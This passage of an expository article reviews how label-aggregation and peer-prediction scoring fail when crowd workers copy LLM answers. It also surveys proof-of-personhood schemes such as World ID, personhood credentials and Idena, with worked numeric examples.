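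3. Re-estimate the truth. The probability that the true answer to a question is h is proportional to π(h) × Γ₁(h, x₁) × Γ₂(h, x₂) × …, where π(h) is the share of all questions with the true answer h and xᵢ is worker i's answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and answers yes, while two others are each right 60% of the time and answer no. If both answers are equally common, the odds of yes are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4. The method puts the chance of yes at 80%, although two of the three workers answered no. A worker's score is their average chance of being right, Σ π(h)Γᵢ(h, h).

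Multiplying the terms in step 3 is correct only if workers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses each annotator's true error rate. The paper also proves that such a method can still get a fixed share of answers wrong however many judges are added, even if every judge is better than chance. This happens when the judges are sometimes all wrong together, because the method treats their agreement as strong evidence. The paper's alternative adds a term for each pair of judges who tend to vote alike, and it improved results on three datasets labelled by six LLMs.

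Copying causes the same problem. Dawid and Skene's method finds the set of true answers that best explains everybody's responses. If enough workers copy the LLM, the best explanation is that the LLM and its copiers are always right and the careful workers are right only 60% of the time. In the example, this happens once about a third of the workers copy, assuming the crowd is large and the careful workers err independently. A developer who trusted the scores would dismiss the careful workers.

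### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction scores workers by how their answers relate to other people's, without trying to find the truth. Its simplest form, output agreement, pays a worker for every answer that matches a peer's. If only 5% of comments are toxic, two workers who always answer "not toxic" without reading the comments match every time and earn the maximum.

Correlated agreement removes this reward. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, compare two workers, i and j, on a question q that both answered. They then subtract a comparison between i's answer to another question, r, and j's answer to a third, s:

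score = T(xᵢ(q), xⱼ(q)) − T(xᵢ(r), xⱼ(s))

T is 1 if two answers count as a match and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the questions used for scoring at random after the work is done, so workers cannot treat them differently. Two people who always answer "not toxic" match on both shared and different questions, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Careful workers in the example match on 80% of shared questions and, by chance, on 50% of different ones, so their average score is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

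With more than two possible answers, the developer also has to decide what counts as a match. Correlated agreement computes

Δ(a, b) = P(i answers a and j answers b on the same question) − P(i answers a) × P(j answers b)

and sets T(a, b) to 1 wherever Δ(a, b) is positive. In the example, Δ is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 for two yeses and the same for two noes, which again adds up to 0.30. The rule makes more difference for grades. When one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, a second grader becomes more likely to give it a 1 or a 2. If only identical grades counted, graders could earn more by reporting 1 for both. Correlated agreement counts a 1 and a 2 as a match, so they gain nothing by merging them.

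Shnayder and colleagues checked how often this matters in 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. A rule that counts only identical grades as agreement met the condition for making honesty the best-paid strategy on about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with more. The developer can estimate Δ from the workers' answers, using one half of the questions to set T for the other half so that workers can't influence the rule that scores them.

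Under this scheme, no combination of strategies earns more on average than honest work, and a worker who ignores the questions earns nothing. But the proof assumes that a worker can learn only one thing about each question, and only by making an effort.

### Cheap signals

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this assumption is often false. A student who grades an essay can see its length and layout at a glance. If all the graders report on length instead of quality, they agree perfectly. Length is an example of a signal that several workers can obtain with almost no effort.

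Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can guarantee that honest effort always pays best if it uses only the workers' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how their judgments are distributed. Such a rule relies only on patterns of agreement, so it cannot distinguish agreement about length from agreement about quality.

An LLM is a far more useful cheap signal than length because it can answer almost any question. Two copiers in the example agree every time and score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, well above the careful workers' 0.30. A copier whose peer is careful scores only 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. If a share c of the peers copy, the average scores are

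careful worker: 0.30 − 0.20c

copier: 0.10 + 0.40c

Copying therefore pays better than honest work only when more than a third of the peers copy, so a worker's best choice depends on what they expect others to do.

Gao and colleagues recommend having trusted evaluators check a random sample of the work, paying workers for agreeing with the evaluators on that sample, and paying a flat amount for the rest. They found that this needs fewer checks than combining checks with peer prediction. Like golden questions, these checks are poorly suited to surveys of taste.

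### Taking the LLM's answer into account

The proof by Gao and colleagues covers rules that use only workers' reports, but a developer can add information of its own. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, have the developer put the questions to an LLM as well. Their conditioned version of correlated agreement compares only questions on which the developer's LLM gave the same answer, k:

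score = T(xᵢ(q), xⱼ(q), k) − T(xᵢ(q), xⱼ(r), k), where the LLM answered k on both q and r

The developer calculates T as before, but separately for each k, and weights the results by how often the LLM gives each answer.

When the LLM answered yes, careful workers answer yes on 60% of the questions, so their answers to two different questions match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. They still agree on 80% of shared questions, and their score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. Copiers answer yes on all of these questions, so their answers always match, whether the questions are the same or different, and their score is 1 − 1 = 0.

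| Pair of workers | Match on the same question | Match on any two questions | Plain score | Match on two questions with the same LLM answer | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 52% | 0.28 |
| One careful, one copier | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 60% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |

An LLM can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the developer's run and each copier's run independently give the model's usual answer 90% of the time. Two copiers then match on 82% of shared questions and on about 70% of pairs of different questions that got the same answer in the developer's run. Their score is about 0.12, still well below the careful workers' score.

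### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels. In the first, MTurk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second contained 10,461 comparisons, each between two chatbot answers. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, rated each pair on a five-point scale. Five LLMs each answered the same questions three times, once for the developer and once for each of two copiers.

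Conditioning did not make the copiers' answers independent. But when the developer used the same model as the copiers, two copiers' answers usually shared less information than two people's did. The one exception was GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, where the researchers' measure of shared information was 0.256 for two copiers and 0.225 for two people.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real workers with cheaters. Up to 20% copied an LLM, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer nine times out of ten. The table shows the results when the copiers used GPT-4. It gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen original worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater.

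| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement on answers that differ from the LLM's | Dawid and Skene | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The conditioned score's advantage is largest on preferences, where the other methods scored 0.65 to 0.70. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, those methods scored no more than 0.40 to 0.45, meaning they tended to rank cheaters above the original workers. The corresponding figure for the conditioned score was 0.77.

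However, this large advantage on preferences appeared only when the copiers used GPT-4. When they used GPT-3.5 or one of three small open models, Dawid and Skene's method achieved 0.92 to 0.97 on the preference data, and the conditioned score achieved 0.91 to 0.93. On the hateful, offensive and toxic labels, the conditioned score beat Dawid and Skene's method with all five models.

A likely explanation is that the weaker models' preferences differed so much from people's that annotators who copied them looked bad at the task, and older methods find bad annotators easily. GPT-4's answers had more in common with people's labels than two experts' answers had with each other, so its copiers looked like excellent annotators, which is the situation where conditioning helps most. Conditioning worked even though GPT-4 was the exception in the earlier test, probably because most of the copiers' peers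 were honest.

The developer does not have to run the LLM on every question. Running it on half of them was enough to beat plain correlated agreement in all but one of the settings tested, and running it on 20% was sometimes enough.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rougher version on written answers, using reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 converted each review into 19 ratings. Before comparing reviewers, the researchers removed the part of those ratings that pointed in the same direction as the ratings of an LLM-written review. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, but it left much room for improvement because human reviews were so inconsistent.

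### What an individual score can support

Some original workers scored below the average cheater. They may have received hard questions, or they may have been real cheaters, since the researchers had to assume that all the original labels were honest. With an area under the curve of 0.85, a threshold that catches 80% of cheaters also flags about 27% of honest workers, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. In a crowd of 100 with 20 cheaters, it would flag 16 cheaters and 21 honest workers. A developer could reasonably use such a score to decide whose work to check, but not to dismiss anyone.

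Peer prediction makes honesty the strategy with the highest average score, but many companies pay a bonus only for scores above a cutoff. A worker who needs a high score may then prefer a risky strategy with a lower average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that no existing method it examined rules this out without strong assumptions. One solution is to use the score as the worker's chance of winning a fixed prize, so that only the average matters. This makes pay depend more on luck, and the paper proposes ways to reduce the extra randomness.

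### Other things that workers can share

The conditioned score removes only what the developer's LLM can predict. Suppose all the copiers use a different LLM that matches the developer's on 75% of the questions. Two copiers then score 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, more than careful workers do. In this example, copying scores higher than careful work unless the two models match on at least 83% of the questions.

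If the developer does not know which model the copiers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several LLMs and keeping each worker's lowest result. This worked in a test where copiers chose between two models and the developer had both. The researchers add that copiers who all use different models are less of a concern, because older methods can detect them as outliers.

That last point is doubtful because Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The nine LLM judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, so copiers who use different models may still support each other's answers. This similarity also makes it easier for a developer to find a model close enough to the one the copiers use.

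Workers can also share a shortcut that has nothing to do with an LLM. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer answer, and the LLM sides with the longer answer 60% of the time. They agree on every question and score 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. One careful person who submits the same judgments through two accounts also scores 0.48. A developer can correct for length by comparing only questions on which the longer answer is in the same position, but it has to think of each such shortcut in advance.

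Workers can even raise their score by combining their own judgment with an LLM's. Suppose careful workers answer yes on 80% of the questions and agree on 92%, for a score of 0.92 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.24. Their LLM answers no on a tenth of the questions. Those answers are unrelated to the workers' judgments, and the developer can't use its own LLM to predict them. Workers who only copy their LLM score 0.18. But if two workers judge every question and then change their answer to no wherever their LLM answered no, they agree on 92.8% of the questions and answer yes on 72%. Their score rises to 0.928 − (0.72² + 0.28²) = 0.33, although the changes make their labels worse.

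Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies unrealistic, since the worker has already done the work. Their guarantee for ordinary cheating covers people who answer some questions honestly and, on the rest, guess or copy regardless of what they think. It doesn't cover people who consult a chatbot only on the hard questions either, though that seems a natural way to use one.

### When the LLM judges as well as people do

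The five models in the experiments are old, and the score may have less to measure with newer ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers also labelled the texts themselves, without discussing them. Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The LLMs also disagreed most on the texts that the researchers disagreed about. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers considerably less than the LLMs did.

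If careful workers agree with the LLM on 80% of the questions, as often as they agree with each other, their answers to different questions with the same LLM answer match 68% of the time. Their conditioned score then falls from 0.28 to 0.12. Two copiers could score about as much just because the LLM's answers vary between runs. If the LLM were always right and careful workers made errors independently, the workers would agree with it 89% of the time and score exactly 0, because their answers would have only the truth in common, and the developer would already have that from the LLM.

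Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable where LLMs clearly surpass people, because whatever people's answers still have in common may be shared mistakes. The method remains useful for questions of taste if people share preferences that an LLM does not predict. Nakamura and colleagues studied coding rules, not preferences, and did not test the conditioned score. There appears to be no published test of that score with current models.

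Paying workers to make an effort also becomes more expensive as the LLM they check improves. Yin, Su and Li study workers who check an AI assistant's answers in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). Careful checking changes the result only when the assistant is wrong, which happens with probability p. They prove that to keep workers making an effort, any payment based on accuracy, including payment for agreement with other workers, must grow without limit as p approaches zero.

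In a simple model, a worker who puts in effort e catches a share e of the assistant's errors, at a cost of e²/2. If the assistant errs with probability p and the worker earns R per correct answer, the worker chooses e = pR. To get workers to catch half the errors, the developer has to pay R = 5 when the assistant errs 10% of the time, and R = 50 when it errs 1% of the time.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a share ρ of the assistant's answers and paying a bonus b for each one that a worker corrects. The worker then chooses e = ρb, whatever the assistant's natural error rate. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, workers again catch half the errors, and the bonuses cost only 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task.

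This method works best when the developer supplies the assistant and can plant errors in it. If workers secretly use another chatbot, the developer would have to find questions that the chatbot gets wrong. Such questions become rarer as models improve, and adding many of them makes the dataset less typical.

Other recent work tries to model the shared bias directly. When human and AI judges agree, the quality-control method described in *JABER* (2026) estimates how likely it is that the label is correct and how likely it is that the judges share a bias. It updates both estimates as new judgments arrive. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the models themselves, scoring one LLM's answer by how much it helps to predict another's.

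### Crypto jurors who earn money by matching the majority

Some cryptocurrency projects settle disputes by paying people for agreeing with each other, so nobody has to know the right verdict to calculate the payments. The best known is Kleros, an online court that runs on Ethereum. Jurors deposit tokens, and the software randomly draws a panel from them. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee and receive part of the deposits of those who did not.

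Kleros relies on economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever answer seems most obvious. Its designers hope that the most obvious answer is the truth. The payment rule is a form of output agreement that rewards matching the majority instead of a single peer and deducts nothing for chance matches.

Such rules can push people towards the same answer even without an LLM. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study people who see evidence of varying strength but can only answer "high" or "low". In their example, the strength each person perceives is a shared value plus individual noise, both averaging zero, and the organiser asks people to answer "high" whenever their perceived strength exceeds 0.1. Someone who perceives 0.11 should answer "high" but expects a peer to do so only 48% of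 the time, so "low" has the higher expected reward. Once people near the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and those just above it have the same reason to switch, until everyone answers "low".

Frongillo and colleagues find that deducting the matches expected by chance can prevent this collapse, but the organiser then has little control over the cutoff people use to choose between answers. Real jurors may be less calculating. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people paid by peer prediction answered truthfully, and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

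A shared LLM makes it much easier for jurors to coordinate. They do not need to contact each other, because each can give the case file to the same popular chatbot and expect others to do the same. Keeping votes secret until everyone has voted does not prevent this.

On a panel of three, one juror believes the claimant is right and expects a juror who judges independently to agree with her 80% of the time. The chatbot favours the other side. If a share c of jurors follow it, each of the other two votes for the claimant with probability 0.8(1 − c). Voting for the claimant pays better only while that probability exceeds 50%, so if she expects more than 37.5% of jurors to follow the chatbot, she earns more by voting against her own judgment.

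The harm depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If it is usually right, the verdicts may be good, but the court is paying three jurors for one opinion. When it is wrong, the rule fines the jurors who noticed the error. The parties also have a reason to write their evidence for the chatbot instead of the jurors, and they can test different versions on it before filing.

The conditioned score is a poor remedy for such a court. It requires each juror to answer many similar questions, but disputes differ and a juror may hear only a few. Jurors whose verdicts always matched the chatbot's would also earn nothing, even if they had studied every case and the chatbot was right. That is acceptable when a developer wants to know what people think beyond what a model can predict, but a court needs the correct verdict even when a chatbot reaches it too.

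## Proving that each account is a different person

The scoring methods in the previous section can fail when one person answers through several accounts. Platforms therefore try to verify people when they sign up, but a "verified" account can mean any of four things:

- A human is behind the account.
- That human has no other account on the platform.
- The platform knows who the human is, or at least facts such as their country.
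- The human does the work.

An account can have some of these properties without the others. Someone with a single account under a pen name is human and unique, but the platform doesn't know who they are. Someone who registers twice with one passport is known to the platform, but can hold two accounts unless it compares passports. A person can also pass every check at sign-up, then have a chatbot do the work.

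The table shows what common methods can establish. World ID's strongest check is an iris scan. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets people prove they are human without giving their name.

| Method | Human | Only one account | Known | Does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No | No |
| Identity document and selfie | Usually | If the platform compares documents | Yes | No |
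| Match with public records | Usually | If the platform compares records | Usually | No |
| World ID iris scan | Yes | Yes, unless someone buys accounts | No | No |
| Personhood credential | If the issuer checks | One per accepted issuer | No | No |
| Vouching by members | If the members are honest | If the members are honest | Only to the members | No |
| Refundable deposit | No | No, but extra accounts cost more | No | No |

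### Phone numbers, documents and public records

A verification code sent to a phone shows only that someone can receive messages at that number, and a code for X (formerly Twitter) costs about ten cents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are too easy to collect to show that two users are different people. Document checks are harder to pass, but fraudsters can buy photos of people holding up their passports, and AI can generate increasingly convincing faces for video calls.

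The polling company Verasight also requires what its panel members report about themselves to match public records such as the voter file, according to its *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). It requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, checks that people take surveys from the place where they registered, and limits how many they take. An invented person would probably fail these checks, but someone who borrows a relative's details might pass, because a match doesn't prove that the details belong to the applicant.

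Matching people to records also doesn't establish who answers a survey. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, Verasight's respondents failed tests for AI agents slightly more often than Prolific's, so the audit gives no sign that matching solves this problem.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues propose credentials with two main features. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one, and nobody can use the credential to trace what its holder does online. Engineers can build this in several ways. In a common design, simplified here, a woman called Maria would use her credential as follows:

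1. Maria's phone generates a long random secret, s. It sends the issuer a sealed version, which hides s but prevents Maria from replacing it later.
2. The issuer checks that Maria is a real person who has not enrolled before, for instance by looking at her passport. It then signs the sealed secret.
3. When Maria joins a labelling platform, her phone computes a pseudonym, H(s, platform name). H is a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input but that nobody can practically reverse.
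4. The phone sends the platform this pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the platform that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer signed, without revealing the secret or the signature.
5. The platform checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym in its list of existing users. If it finds the pseudonym there, it refuses to open another account.

Maria can't get a second account with the same credential because her phone would produce the same pseudonym again. She has a different pseudonym on another website, and the sites can't match the two pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help, because only Maria's phone holds s. The issuer knows that she has a credential but not where she uses it.

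The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person online. But a platform that accepts four issuers lets one person open four accounts. Four accounts would be enough to change the median in the earlier formality example.

Anonymity is also less useful on a labelling platform than on a public voting site, because a company that pays Maria by bank transfer will probably learn her name anyway. The company may need to know her country or qualifications too. She could prove those with additional credentials, but each fact she reveals makes her easier to identify.

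### World ID and its regulators

World, formerly Worldcoin, runs the largest network of this kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that develops it. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code, which the system compares with the codes of people already enrolled. According to *Prevent Double Human*, signumgc's newsletter account of a World event, the Orb requires no name or document.

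About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Biometric Update had earlier reported 10 million verified people in *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. Only about 1.1 million users were in North America, fewer than one in 300 people there. A labelling company that required a World ID today would therefore lose nearly all of its American annotators.

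A World ID can also rest on a much weaker check, because users can verify themselves with a selfie or a government document instead of an iris scan, and each company that accepts World ID chooses the level it requires. *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that people in those countries could download the World ID app by October 2026, but that the "Proof of Human" level still required a visit to an Orb. World's partners include Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*), none of which is a labelling company.

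Several regulators have tried to stop or limit World's iris scans. On 24 November 2025, Thailand's data protection committee ordered World to suspend them and delete 1.2 million records, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Committee ordered suspension and deletion of iris-scan records*. The committee considered people's consent insufficient. World's Thai operation paused scanning but planned to challenge the order in court, Biometric Update reports. Brazil and the Philippines had already banned the project, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025).

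Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes that it had collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024 and was still comparing with those of new users. The foundation must erase them within a week of the decision becoming final. Spain's regulator warned in February 2026 that a planned relaunch in Barcelona could violate European data protection law. PPC Land (2026) notes that the warning was a precaution, not a finding that World had broken the law.

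World's developer replies that the German decision concerns methods it no longer uses. Its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, told Biometric Update that the old process stored the codes in a database and that a cryptographic protocol now splits each code into three pieces. This makes a leak less dangerous, which matters because people can't replace their irises as they would a password.

Erasure and uniqueness still conflict after the codes are split, because the system needs some record of a person's first visit to recognise them if they enrol again. If a worker banned from a platform for submitting chatbot text can have their enrolment record erased and enrol again, they receive a new secret and so a new pseudonym, and the platform can't recognise them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that replacing credentials too easily would undermine the limit of one per person, but people who lose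 their phones need replacements.

### Vouching and deposits

Some networks rely on members' judgments of one another instead of official documents. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews this approach. To join one such network, Proof of Humanity, an applicant submits a video and a refundable deposit, and at least one existing member has to vouch for them. Any member has several days to challenge the application. If Kleros, the online court from the previous section, upholds the challenge, the challenger can take the deposit. Otherwise the applicant gets it back.

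A deposit doesn't prove who paid it, but it makes fake accounts riskier. In the earlier example of an account that earns $5, farming stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 90%. A $20 deposit would lower that threshold to 18%.

An honest applicant eventually gets the deposit back, but must have the money to begin with. Twenty dollars is about three and a half days of median income in Indonesia, based on figures in *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024). A platform could instead hold back part of a worker's first earnings, which would require no savings but would make workers wait for that pay.

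### When a verified person hands over the account

A platform can verify who owns an account without knowing who or what does the work. Suppose a woman in Toronto passes a passport check and an iris scan with her own passport and eyes, then rents out her account, as some owners of labelling accounts do. She can still forward any code the platform texts her and take a new selfie every week if it wants one. If she instead keeps the account but pastes each task into a chatbot, even a selfie every minute wouldn't reveal this, because she would still be the person in the picture.

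None of the methods in the table reliably prevents this. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to AI systems, if services let one credential open many accounts. They also acknowledge that a service may struggle to notice when someone with a single account lets an AI use it after signing up. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours, but a user can schedule the software to stop at night.

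World offers a tool, AgentKit, that lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents. This can help a shop check whether a real customer sent an agent. But for a labelling company that wants human judgments, the credential isn't evidence that a human did the task, because an agent can use it too.

People also sell verified accounts outright. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese websites offered World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 at one point. World has published plans for a face check on the user's phone to confirm that the original owner is using the credential, but it acknowledges that the phone and its camera can't be fully trusted.

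### Idena's paid account holders

The best evidence about paid control of verified accounts comes from Idena, a blockchain that launched in 2019 and tried to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles during the same two minutes. Douceur had recommended simultaneous tests like this. Idena's test kept bots from creating accounts during the study period, which ended in May 2022, and few people could manage two accounts at once.

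The rewards were often worth only $2 to $14 a round, but they attracted operators who paid other people to solve the puzzles. The operators held the secret keys to the accounts and collected the tokens. One Russian operator admitted in 2020 to finding more than 500 participants.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined the 31 groups of accounts that had ever exceeded 100 members. Accounts in the same group transacted at the same time or one after another, and their earnings went to the operator's wallet, which suggests that one person held all the group's keys. After combining groups with financial ties, the researchers counted 23 operators. In May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and almost half of the rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts.

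The payments don't show whether the account holders understood the arrangement. Some operators said they were serving willing customers, for example by keeping the software running. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most operators were exploiting people, partly because they found no advertisements for such services and no customer complaints. This is weak evidence, since dissatisfied customers may not have known where to complain. Coauthors Nikulin and Berman also hold Idena tokens, and Nikulin founded Idena. Whether or not the account holders were exploited, their accounts' votes were not independent.

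Idena largely prevented one-time sales of accounts by locking a fifth of each account's earnings as a stake. Anyone with the key could withdraw the stake by closing the account, so a buyer risked losing it if the seller had kept a copy of the key. Operators avoided this problem by controlling the keys themselves and paying people for each round. A labelling company that required a deposit could likewise expect people to rent out their accounts instead of selling them.

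In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join a group openly, but counted each group as one voter, much as dataset builders can count similar accounts as one source. By May 2022, groups of more than 15 accounts held only 2.4% of the votes. But their share of accounts had grown from 22% in June 2021 to 61%, because Idena still paid rewards for every account and running a group had become cheaper. Operators who wanted votes more than money would have had a reason to keep their groups secret.

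### Why a limit per person can still help

Adler and colleagues don't expect credentials to stop every misuse, but they argue that one person with one deceptive account does much less damage than one person with a thousand. A platform can also make bans last, because a banned operator would have to find another real person to open a new account.

Finding people costs more than buying phone codes. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging a system by how much an attacker pays for each additional account. In the earlier example of an attack on Arena's ranking, phone codes for the 180 accounts would cost $18, while 180 World IDs would cost $5,400 at the alleged price of $30 each. The higher price would deter a bored fan, but perhaps not someone with a large bet on the ranking.

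Checking that each account belongs to a different person does little to stop those people from all submitting the same chatbot's answers. A developer who needs stronger evidence that people did the work could have annotators label in a supervised room without phones, but this would make the pool of annotators much smaller.

### Who gets left out

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics. Others have documents but don't want to give a labelling company a copy, which is reasonable given that Scale left spreadsheets about its workers publicly accessible.

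These exclusions matter most when annotators are supposed to represent the public. Suppose 10% of a population have no documents, and 60% of them find a certain chatbot answer offensive, compared with 30% of everyone else. The true share is then 33%, but a survey that requires documents would report 30%. Without the requirement, an account farmer who controlled a tenth of the accounts and always answered "not offensive" would lower the result to 29.7%, so the document check would distort the result about as much as the farmer would.

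Defenders of personhood credentials reply that these credentials can include more people than document checks do. An issuer can rely on biometrics or personal acquaintances, and a service can make the credential optional. Adler and colleagues also argue that without them, websites may demand full identification from everyone. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, but their paper does not endorse any particular system.

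In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), Bryan Ford argues that systems built on identity leave people vulnerable to exclusion, theft and coercion. One alternative he analyses is the "pseudonym party", where people gather in person at simultaneous events and each receives one digital token. Attendees don't need documents, and each person can attend only one event because they all happen at the same time. But people who can't travel or get time off work would miss out, and those who attend could still sell their tokens.
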